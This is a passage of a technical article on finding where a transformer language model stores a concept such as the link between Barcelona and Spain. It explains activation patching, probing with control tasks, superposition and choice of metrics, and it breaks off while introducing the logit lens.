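# Locating where a neural network stores a concept, and tracing how it was learned

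## What it means for a model to hold a concept, and how the search proceeds

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until those scores fit a very large collection of text. Nobody enters facts one by one, yet a trained model given "City: Barcelona, Country:" gives "Spain" a high score, and it favours "China" when "Beijing" replaces "Barcelona". *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used this pair of prompts to compare methods for locating behaviour in models of up to 12 billion weights.

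A concept is a category, entity or property that people can name and that the model may represent, such as Barcelona or Spain. An association is a learned link by which one concept makes the model more likely to produce another, such as the link between a city and a country or between a profession and a gender. Localization means finding which parts of the network carry a given concept or association. Where the link between Barcelona and Spain is located depends on what parts the network has and on what the searcher means by "where".

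### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Kramár and colleagues picked places whose names form a single token, so "Barcelona" occupies one position in the prompt. Each position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this description, in which the stream does no processing itself but carries information between layers. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

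A layer contains several attention heads and one MLP layer (many authors write "feed-forward network"). An attention head copies information from one token position to another, while an MLP layer processes each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of layer $l$ at position $i$ as two additions, here in slightly adapted notation:

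$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}\big(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}\big)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}\big(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\big)$$

The vector $x_i^{l-1}$ is the stream after the previous layer. The sum runs over the layer's $H$ heads, each of which can use information from position $i$ and earlier positions. The equations omit a normalization step that rescales the vector before each part of the layer uses it.

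The final vector is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all heads and MLP layers. A last matrix turns that vector into scores, so the score of "Spain" also splits into one share for each of these parts. Each share measures only the part's direct contribution. A head in layer 3 may matter a great deal because an MLP layer in layer 8 uses its output, even if its direct share is near zero.

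Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. The model has to produce "Spain" at the end of the prompt, several tokens after "Barcelona", so at least one head must carry information about the city to that later position. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head does two computations with separate weights, one that determines which position to copy from and one that determines what to copy.

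The units inside an MLP layer are neurons, and the layer's output is a sum over them:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g\big(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u\big)$$

The input weights $w^{\text{in}}_u$ detect a pattern, the function $g$ turns the strength of the match into a number $n_u$, and the neuron adds its output vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$ multiplied by $n_u$. A neuron whose input weights matched "Barcelona" and whose output vector pushed toward "Spain" would be the simplest way to store the association. Researchers look for facts in the MLP layer partly because it can be seen this way, as a memory with keys and values.

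In the formula, each $w$ is a set of weights, which stay fixed after training. The $x$ and $n$ are activations, the numbers that a part of the model produces while it processes one input. Anything the model retains about Barcelona between prompts must be in the weights, but most search methods measure activations. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, which has 70 billion weights.

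### Three meanings of "where"

Researchers who report that a concept is "in layer 12" may mean one of three things: that a probe, a small classifier, can read the concept from that layer's activations; that changing those activations changes the output; or that the layer's weights store the link. These claims need different evidence, and an invented network shows how much they can differ.

Suppose the stream has three numbers at each position. At the city's position, the first number is +1 for Barcelona and −1 for Beijing, and the other two are 0. MLP layer A reads the first number and writes the country into the second, as +1 for Spain and −1 for China. A later MLP layer, B, copies the second number into the third, which nothing afterwards reads. Attention head C then copies the second number to the last position and multiplies it by 4. The result is the network's output, the score of "Spain"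 minus the score of "China", which is +4 for Barcelona and −4 for Beijing.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on Barcelona but replace the output of one part with the output that part produced on Beijing.

| Part | Can a probe read the country from its output? | Score after the replacement | Do its weights pair cities with countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (MLP layer) | yes | −4 | yes |
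| B (MLP layer) | yes | +4, unchanged | no |
| C (attention head) | yes | −4 | no |

A probe identifies all three parts, and patching gives equally strong evidence for A and C. But C would copy any country. If we replace its weights with those of a copying head from a network that never learned geography, the answer is still "Spain", whereas replacing A's weights with ones from such a network loses the answer.

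Trained networks show the same separations. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions that carried depth barely changed accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. However, the models are tiny, and further interventions indicated that the depth signal does have some use, because it helps determine where the head attends.

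*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports a similar result in a 28-layer network. It examines a direction that tracks authority, which influences whether a model follows a statement in the prompt or its own memory. When the experimenters moved the direction between facts about countries and facts about states, it remained readable but had essentially no effect on the model's choice. The estimated effects were −0.038 and −0.049, even after a correction for changed prompt wording.

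A probe's result also depends on the token position. At the position where the model must answer, a probe may pick up a property that the model stores with a word, or one that it assembles only because the prompt contains a question. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) separates the two by probing the word in a carrier phrase without a question. Across 16 models, the part that depended on the question grew with model size, but the part that came with the word alone did not grow reliably. So for Barcelona, a successful probe at the end of the prompt is weak evidence about what the model stores at the city's own position.

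It is harder to show that a component can have an effect without storing the link in its weights, because this requires intervening on the weights. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a version trained further to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one head or neuron at a time from the second model into the first and measured how much of the relevant internal state was restored. The candidate sources were in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers mainly gathered and routed what they received. Because the study concerns instruction following, it tells us little about where facts are stored, but it does suggest that the danger illustrated by head C of the invented network is realistic.

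A concept may also have no single location. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different weights support the same fact when the format of the task changes, so the weights used to complete a "Country:" line might differ from those used to answer a multiple-choice question about Barcelona. If someone edits a layer and the model then places Barcelona in France, the edit shows that the layer can override the answer, but not that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that such an experiment leaves open whether editing another layer would have worked as well or better. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) argues that finding the right weights is only a starting point for explaining how a prompt turns stored knowledge into an answer.

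### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

Narrowing the search to one neuron, the smallest unit of an MLP layer, may not isolate a concept, because neurons often fire for several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names in one context and for dates or pieces of program code in another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that some neurons match one clean concept, but that this seems rare in large language models.

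The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one concept. With more features than neurons, each feature cannot have a neuron to itself. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the problem with three colours in two dimensions, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Place the colours 120 degrees apart:

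$$\text{red} = (1,\,0), \quad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

We can read a colour back by taking the dot product of the activation with that colour's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only red is present, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the recovery is exact. If red and green are present together, each reads ½ instead of 1, and if all three colours are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. The first neuron takes the value 1 for red and −½ for both green and blue, so it responds to every colour but doesn't represent any one of them.

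The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated this with small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions, by varying how rarely each feature occurred. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so most possible collisions never happen. A rare concept such as Barcelona should therefore be a better candidate for shared dimensions than a feature that nearly every sentence needs. However, sharing dimensions makes features harder to decode. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a reviewer's account of the theory, a single linear map that can read back every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number active, while a more elaborate sparse decoder needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number.

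*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses that superposition and polysemanticity are related but not identical. Two features in two dimensions can have orthogonal directions, and so not be in superposition, but if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes, both neurons respond to both features. In an MLP layer, the function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, because one could rotate it, adjust all the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate of the stream is therefore a poor candidate for "the Spain unit". This has led many researchers to look for directions instead, often with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many.

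### From single neurons to causal interventions

Researchers have changed their choice of unit more than once. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) trace the practice back to 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams inspected every weight and activation of a small network to see what it had learned. Networks soon grew too large to inspect this way. When large image classifiers arrived after 2012, researchers turned to visualizing what their parts responded to. *Feature Visualization* (2017) helped make polysemantic neurons in vision networks widely known, and the later Circuits thread tried to reverse-engineer such networks piece by piece. By 2019, Bau and colleagues were intervening on specific neurons in image generators to change recognizable things in the pictures.

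Between about 2016 and 2019, many groups studying language trained classifiers, called probes, on the activations of translation systems and early transformers and found grammatical structure there. Mueller and colleagues note that these studies lacked consistent baselines and seldom checked whether the model used what the probe found. In 2020, Vig and colleagues changed the standard by measuring how far the output moved when they set each neuron or attention head to a counterfactual value. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues analyzed very small transformers made only of attention, and acknowledged having had much less success with MLP layers.

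Researchers localizing concepts in transformers have nevertheless concentrated on neurons and studied attention heads less, according to *From Concepts to Components* (2025). The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) reports that Bills and colleagues proposed an automatic procedure in 2023 for labelling all the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Interest in directions and sparse autoencoders grew during the same period, largely because so many neurons were hard to label cleanly.

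### The staged search

Researchers can search in stages instead of committing to one unit from the start. They test large parts of the network first, then examine smaller parts only inside those that passed. Two further stages address where the concept is stored and how it was learned.

| Stage | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the concept | Which prompts involve it, which matched prompts do not, and what number measures the difference in output? |
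| 2. Layers | At what depth, and at which token positions, does the output depend on it? |
| 3. Heads and MLP layers | Which parts of those layers account for the effect? |
| 4. Neurons or features | Which units or directions inside those parts? |
| 5. Weights | Do the parts found hold the association, or do they pass on what other parts hold? |
| 6. Training history | When did the association form, and what in training produced it? |

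Searching in this order reduces the number of model runs, since an exact test of one component takes at least one run. In a hypothetical model with 40 layers, each with 40 heads and an MLP layer of 20,000 neurons, testing every neuron takes 800,000 runs for one pair of prompts. A staged search might test the 40 layers, then the 41 parts (40 heads and the MLP layer) in each of four layers that passed, then the neurons in two MLP layers that passed. That takes 40 + 164 + 40,000 runs, about a twentieth as many.

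The saving is legitimate only if a large part that shows no effect contains no small part that matters. Kramár and colleagues, who tested a version of this strategy under the name "Hierarchical", assume additivity, which means that replacing a set of components together changes the output by roughly the sum of the changes from replacing each one alone. Strictly, the searcher must also assume that no part contains large effects that cancel, because a layer with effects of +3 and −3 would show no total effect.

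The test must also be one that the large part could fail. Mueller and colleagues point out that all the model's information passes through the full output of a layer. If an experimenter replaces the whole stream at every position with the stream from the Beijing prompt, the model gives the answer to the Beijing prompt, whichever layer the experimenter chose. A useful layer test therefore replaces less, for instance the stream at one position or only what the layer itself added.

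Within a stage, researchers often rank the candidates with a method that takes little compute, then run the causal test only on the top-ranked ones. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes using both probes and gradient scores for this ranking. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) searches at two levels in models that handle images as well as text. Masking more of the top-ranked heads increased the damage up to a point but added little beyond it, so the paper set the cut-off at 30 heads in one model and 25 in another.

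How small a unit to search for depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues judge a unit by how few parts it needs, how broadly it applies, how little else it affects and how faithful it is to the original model, and no unit does best on all four. Full layers are few and easy to test, but knowing that a concept is somewhere in layer 12 explains little about how the model uses it. Heads and neurons can still be listed one by one, though most serve several purposes. Directions tend to be easier to interpret, but there are infinitely many, and finding them takes extra training that can yield directions the model itself does not use. Someone who only wants to know where to edit a model may therefore be able to search only at the level of layers. For explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, Mueller and colleagues recommend starting from directions found by an unsupervised method such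 as a sparse autoencoder. When a researcher already has a hypothesis about the mechanism, Mueller and colleagues think it is better to search for a subspace of several dimensions to match each variable in the hypothesis.

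## Turning a concept into prompts and a measurement

Researchers measure how the model's output changes between one prompt and another, whatever size of component they are looking for. "Spain" is too broad a concept to measure this way, because it covers a location, a language, a football team and the spelling of a word, and different components may handle each. Researchers can test a narrower association, such as the model scoring "Spain" above the country of some other city when a prompt names a Spanish city and asks for its country. The test requires many prompts that depend on this association, a counterfactual prompt for each that differs only in the city, and a number to compute from the output.

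### Designing the counterfactual prompts

*Week 5*, a Northeastern University course page on locating computations in language models, gives the usual rules for such prompt pairs: change only the concept under study, keep the sentence structure and length the same, and repeat the change in varied contexts. To study gender, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, compared "but her favorite color is" with "but his favorite color is" and measured the probability of "pink". The one word that differs has a clear effect on what comes next.

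The choice of counterfactual determines which components an experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with prompts about the Colosseum.

| Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt | What the comparison can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Recognition of the landmark and recall of its location |
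| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | The language of the prompt |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | The choice of which attribute to recall |

Comparing two prompts cannot reveal components that behave the same way on both. For example, the answer to both the Barcelona and Beijing prompts is a country, so the comparison misses the components that make the model answer with a country rather than, say, a mayor.

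In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed that the choice of which word to change in a prompt can affect which attention heads are found. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", no scoring method detected more than one of the three. When they instead changed "Mary" and the first "John" to random names, the logit difference detected all three. However, this second design missed the four earlier heads that control the name movers, three of which the first design had found.

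Some concepts do not fit into pairs. Fabien also tried American politics, with prompts about Republican and Democratic states that should end in "red" or "blue", and got poor results. The dataset may have been too small or noisy, or the model may not represent the concept in a single direction. If two prompts differ in more than the concept, replacing only the concept's part of the activations will not reproduce the whole change in output, so the score is a lower bound.

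### The three runs

Activation patching, in its most common form, takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Barcelona prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the counterfactual run, the model processes the Beijing prompt and the researcher records its output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Beijing prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the Barcelona prompt. All later components then compute as usual from what they receive.

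The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest. "Barcelona" and "Beijing" are at the same position, so each activation has an exact counterpart in the other run. The researcher doesn't need to test positions before the city. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) points out that the activations there are identical in both runs, because a token can draw only on earlier tokens.

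Let $m$ be the measurement, here the logit difference, which is the score of "Spain" minus the score of "China". The effect of component $c$ is

$$E(c) = m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{counterfactual}}$$

and dividing by the whole gap between the two prompts gives a normalized version, the recovery:

$$R(c) = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{counterfactual}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

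A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full preference for "Spain". The value can exceed 1 if the patch pushes the output past the clean run, or fall below 0 if it pushes the output further away from the clean run.

One can also run the experiment in reverse, inserting the activation from the Beijing prompt into the Barcelona run. Kramár and colleagues define a component's effect this way, average it over prompt pairs and take the absolute value. The normalized damage is

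$$D(c) = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. P is an MLP layer at the city's position and Q is an attention head.

| Run | "Spain" | "China" | Logit difference | Normalized result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona prompt (clean) | 15 | 10 | +5 | |
| Beijing prompt (counterfactual) | 10 | 13 | −3 | |
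| Beijing prompt, P from Barcelona | 12 | 11 | +1 | recovery 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Beijing prompt, Q from Barcelona | 10 | 10 | 0 | recovery 3/8 = 0.38 |
| Barcelona prompt, P from Beijing | 14 | 11 | +3 | damage 2/8 = 0.25 |

P looks important in both directions, though twice as important in one as in the other. Q's recovery is more doubtful, because the patch only lowered the score for "China" and did not raise the score for "Spain". Q may carry something about China, or the patch may have disrupted the run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any damage that makes the model less certain improves the logit difference, because it most lowers the score of the counterfactual answer, which was the highest. Printing the two scores separately shows whether a recovery comes only from a lower counterfactual score.

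An average over pairs can also understate the effect of components that matter for only some of them. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components with a real effect on one particular name and almost none on the others. A researcher looking for the link between Barcelona and Spain in particular should therefore keep the results for each pair.

### Whether a component suffices and whether the model needs it

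Heimersheim and Nanda call inserting clean activations into a counterfactual run "denoising" and inserting counterfactual activations into a clean run "noising". Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, noising tests whether the component is necessary for it, and the two can give completely different results.

They explain this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises "Prize" when it receives both words. The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Inserting only the head's clean activation does not restore "Prize", because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Inserting the neuron's clean activation does restore it. Denoising therefore finds the neuron but misses the head, while noising finds both, because disrupting either one breaks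 the answer.

Redundant components reverse the pattern. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, replacing one head's activation in the clean run with its counterfactual activation preserves the answer, and inserting one clean activation into the counterfactual run restores it. Trained models contain such redundancy. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads that become active when a name mover head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution. This compensation shrinks the original component's effect but usually leaves it visible.

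A sufficiency result does not show that a neuron produces the answer on its own. The neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's computation, so inserting it restores the answer even when the head contributes nothing in that run. The same caution applies to a copying head such as C in the invented network.

If the budget allows, it is best to run both directions on at least the leading candidates. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used 160 prompt pairs in a 36-layer model, patching from short-term to long-term prompts and separately from long-term to short-term ones, because the model might not represent the two symmetrically. It counted an effect only if the 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

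### Random noise or a matched word

Instead of writing a second prompt, a researcher can corrupt the first one by adding random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution to the model's input vectors for "Barcelona". These numbers typically have a spread three times that of the model's token vectors. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to trace facts through GPT models. It doesn't require a matching city, so it is easy to apply to any list of facts.

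To compare noise with word swaps, Zhang and Nanda collected 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored GPT-2 XL's MLP activations at the last token of the subject, in a window of five adjacent layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped the subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times lower with swaps than with noise. The choice between the two methods can therefore change how strongly the results support the claim that the middle layers recall facts.

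Noise does not always exaggerate the peak, however. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. In a task where GPT-2 small has to follow a year with a later one, the methods identified mostly different heads, and only swapping the years gave results consistent with earlier, more detailed work.

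Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on ordinary text. Their best evidence comes from the sentences about John and Mary. On clean sentences, the name movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. After noise on the second "John", their attention was almost even, at 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the heads that control the name movers brought the normalized logit difference back to 1.04 after a word swap but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swapping words wherever a matched word exists.

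Later tests mostly support that advice. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) compared noise with neutral replacement words on 30 prompts, using a trigger that switches a model from English to French. The results diverged at early layers. The paper attributes this to the noise doing so much damage that the next heads could not assemble the trigger even after a patch. At a late MLP layer, prompts with high recovery under one method tended to have high recovery under the other. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a worse failure in a particle physics classifier. Noise at every strength tested reversed the sign of the gap used to normalize recovery scores, so the scores could not be compared with those from realistic changes to the input.

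Researchers still use noise to trace facts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) does so, but scores the result by logit difference and confirms the chosen layers on separate cases. Using matched words instead of noise may still push activations outside the model's natural range, because a patched run mixes activations from two prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, including ones without noise, often produce such activations.

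The measured effect also depends on how many layers one patches at once. Zhang and Nanda, using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, compared the effect of restoring several MLP layers at once with the sum of the layers' separate effects. The peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. A staged search therefore relies on effects that add up only approximately, and Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first.

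Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a similar sensitivity when testing whole circuits. Small changes in how they disabled the rest of the model strongly affected how well a circuit appeared to reproduce the model's behaviour. A result is hard to judge unless the report states the counterfactual, the direction and the components replaced.

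### Probability, log probability or logit difference

The model converts its scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so the same change in score can change a probability by a lot or a little, depending on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The invented results for component P illustrate this, if we suppose that "Spain" and "China" are the only possible answers.

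| Measurement | Recovery (Barcelona's activation in the Beijing run) | Damage (Beijing's activation in the Barcelona run) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "Spain" | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Log probability of "Spain" | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The probability of "Spain" is 0.993 in the clean run, and the reverse patch lowers it only to 0.953. Measured by either kind of probability, P would look essential in one experiment and irrelevant in the other.

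Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of metric can change where a fact appears to be stored. They summed the effects of MLP layers on factual prompts with swapped subjects. The total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Someone who used only probability would have more reason to conclude that the model recalls a fact at the last token of the subject.

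Measuring probability can also miss components that lower the score of the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that do this to the correct name. After a word swap, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could reduce that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda flagged a head only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a drop of about 0.027. One of the two heads caused a drop of 0.022, so it was not flagged. Both were detected when the effect was measured by logit difference.

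A ratio of probabilities can cause the opposite error. When Zhang and Nanda recomputed a published metric for arithmetic, they got an extremely sharp peak, mainly because the metric divides by the tiny probability of the right answer in the counterfactual run.

The components' contributions to the logit difference also nearly add up, so a head that adds 1 to the difference counts as 1 whatever the other components do. A component that raises the logits of all country names equally doesn't change the difference. But the difference depends on which wrong answer is chosen, and Kramár and colleagues, who used log probability for their main results, note that this answer may not be a meaningful comparison when several continuations are plausible. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) adds that probabilities, unlike two raw scores, show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary.

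Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics, since each takes little computation once the runs are done. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They advise against using accuracy for exploration, because a component can contribute a lot without changing the top answer.

### Errors that begin with the prompts

Even a carefully chosen pair may differ in more than one way. Barcelona and Beijing are in different countries, but they are also on different continents, and Beijing is a capital. A component that tracks continents could therefore be mistaken for one that tracks countries. Other replacements help separate these differences. Replacing Barcelona with Lisbon changes the country but not the continent, so a component that matters for the Beijing swap but not the Lisbon one probably tracks something broader than the country. Replacing Barcelona with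 Madrid changes the city and its status as a capital but should leave "Spain" unchanged. Fabien also tested the gender direction on unrelated concepts, because a direction that carries much more than gender would still pass a test on gender alone.

Tokenization causes errors that are invisible in the written prompt. If one city takes two tokens and the other takes one, every later position shifts, and a patch inserts an activation in the wrong place. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore compares the two prompts token by token and excludes pairs of unequal length. Answers also need checking, because different answers can share a first token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores a country name of several tokens by its first token, which works only if the first tokens differ. If "South Korea" and "South Africa" both begin with the token "South", the logit difference is zero whatever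 the model has learned. Researchers can drop such pairs or add up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each answer.

Another way to control the answers is to list them in the prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) includes five options, such as France and Spain, in prompts about capitals. This makes scoring simple, but the model can copy the answer from the prompt, so patching may find components used for choosing among options as well as those used for recall.

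If the model has not learned the fact, there is no association to locate. The logit difference should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the counterfactual one. One should also check the model's top answer, because it may score "Spain" above "China" but "Italy" above both. Kramár and colleagues chose their city pair so that even their smallest model, with 410 million weights, did well on both prompts. Zhang and Nanda discarded arithmetic problems that the model got wrong. Such filtering limits the claim to facts the model can produce.

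Weak knowledge also distorts the normalized score. If the logit difference is +0.2 on one prompt and −0.1 on the other, the gap is 0.3, and an accidental change of 0.3 counts as full recovery. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) caps recovery values at the 5th and 95th percentiles to limit the influence of such cases. Reporting the unnormalized effect as well lets readers see whether the gap was large enough to divide by.

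Finally, a patch may succeed only because it swaps the input word. Just after the first layer, the residual stream at the city's position still mostly encodes the city's name, so inserting Barcelona's stream there amounts to changing the city in the prompt, and the model answers "Spain". Near the last layer, a patch at the final position can similarly replace the finished answer. Fabien treats success in the first or last layers as a warning and looks for an effect in the middle layers. Another check is to ask the model to repeat the city, since a patch that carries only the country should leave the answer as "Beijing", while an answer of "Barcelona" shows that the patch carried the name.

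If a patch also works on new kinds of prompts, that is further evidence that it does more than swap one word for another. Fabien used English sentences to find a gender direction in the middle layers of GPT-J, and it also worked on French sentences. But in a later note Fabien reported much weaker results on ordinary web text with pronouns and names swapped, and removing the direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests. Success on a few handwritten templates may therefore be weak evidence of how the model handles the concept elsewhere.

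## Finding the layers

Searching by layer shows at which layers and token positions the preference for "Spain" depends on the city. Researchers mostly use three tools. A probe shows where the country can be read from the activations, the logit lens shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer, and activation patching shows where changing the activations changes the answer. Only patching tests cause and effect. The other two take much less computation, since one pass through the model yields every layer's activations, and they help researchers decide where to patch.

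### Training a probe at each layer

To probe for the country of a city, a researcher runs the model on many prompts that name cities and saves the residual stream at the city's position after every layer. Each saved vector $x$ gets the right country as its label. A linear probe then learns a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ so that

$$p = \text{softmax}(A x + b)$$

gives that country a high probability, where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. The researcher trains one probe per layer and compares their accuracy on examples kept out of the training.

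A probe may be accurate only because it has learned the association itself. If Barcelona appears in both the training and the test examples, the probe can memorize that its vector goes with Spain, even if the network never learned geography. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training a second probe to predict those labels. The model cannot have learned the random labels, so the second probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones.

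They tried this on parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer:

| Probe | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, did not reliably help.

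Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that this alone may explain its higher accuracy.

In the city example, the control task would assign each city a random country. Testing the probe only on cities it wasn't trained on also helps, because it can't rely on memorized pairs. If a probe trained on Madrid and Seville also assigns Barcelona to Spain, the information probably comes from the model, although the probe may have learned only that the name looks Spanish.

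*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while its random label never changes, so the best solution to the control task is a lookup table. The real task and the control task therefore differ in more than whether the model learned them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially, though it should have stayed the same if the task measured only the probe's capacity. A difference in selectivity between two layers may thus partly reflect how well each preserves the identity of the word, so it is safer to report accuracy on both tasks than to rank layers by selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive, since the probe may or may not have relied on irrelevant features.

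A control can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from unsuccessful internal states along a model's chain of reasoning. Such a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The experimenters therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, on average by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For cities, one could shuffle the countries within each continent, so that the control probe could use only the continent to predict the country.

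Even perfect probe accuracy shows only that the information is available. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. That rules out memorization by the probe, but the model may still not use the information, just as transformers trained on brackets made little use of nesting depth. The residual stream makes this likely. Once a layer writes the country into the stream, it stays there until another layer overwrites it, so a probe can succeed at ten later layers that don't use it. The layer where accuracy first rises is therefore more informative than the layer where it peaks.

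### Reading a prediction with the logit lens

A probe also needs labels chosen in advance, as a course page by Bau Lab points out, so it can find only what the researcher thought of looking for. The logit lens avoids this by using the model's own output matrix. Let $x^l$ be the stream after layer $l$, $F^k$ what layer $k$ adds to it, LN the final normalization and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the last vector into scores. The model's scores are

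$$\text{LN}\Big[x^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F^{k}\Big] W_U$$

and the lens simply leaves out the later layers:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{l}) = \text{LN}\big[x^{l}\big]\, W_U$$

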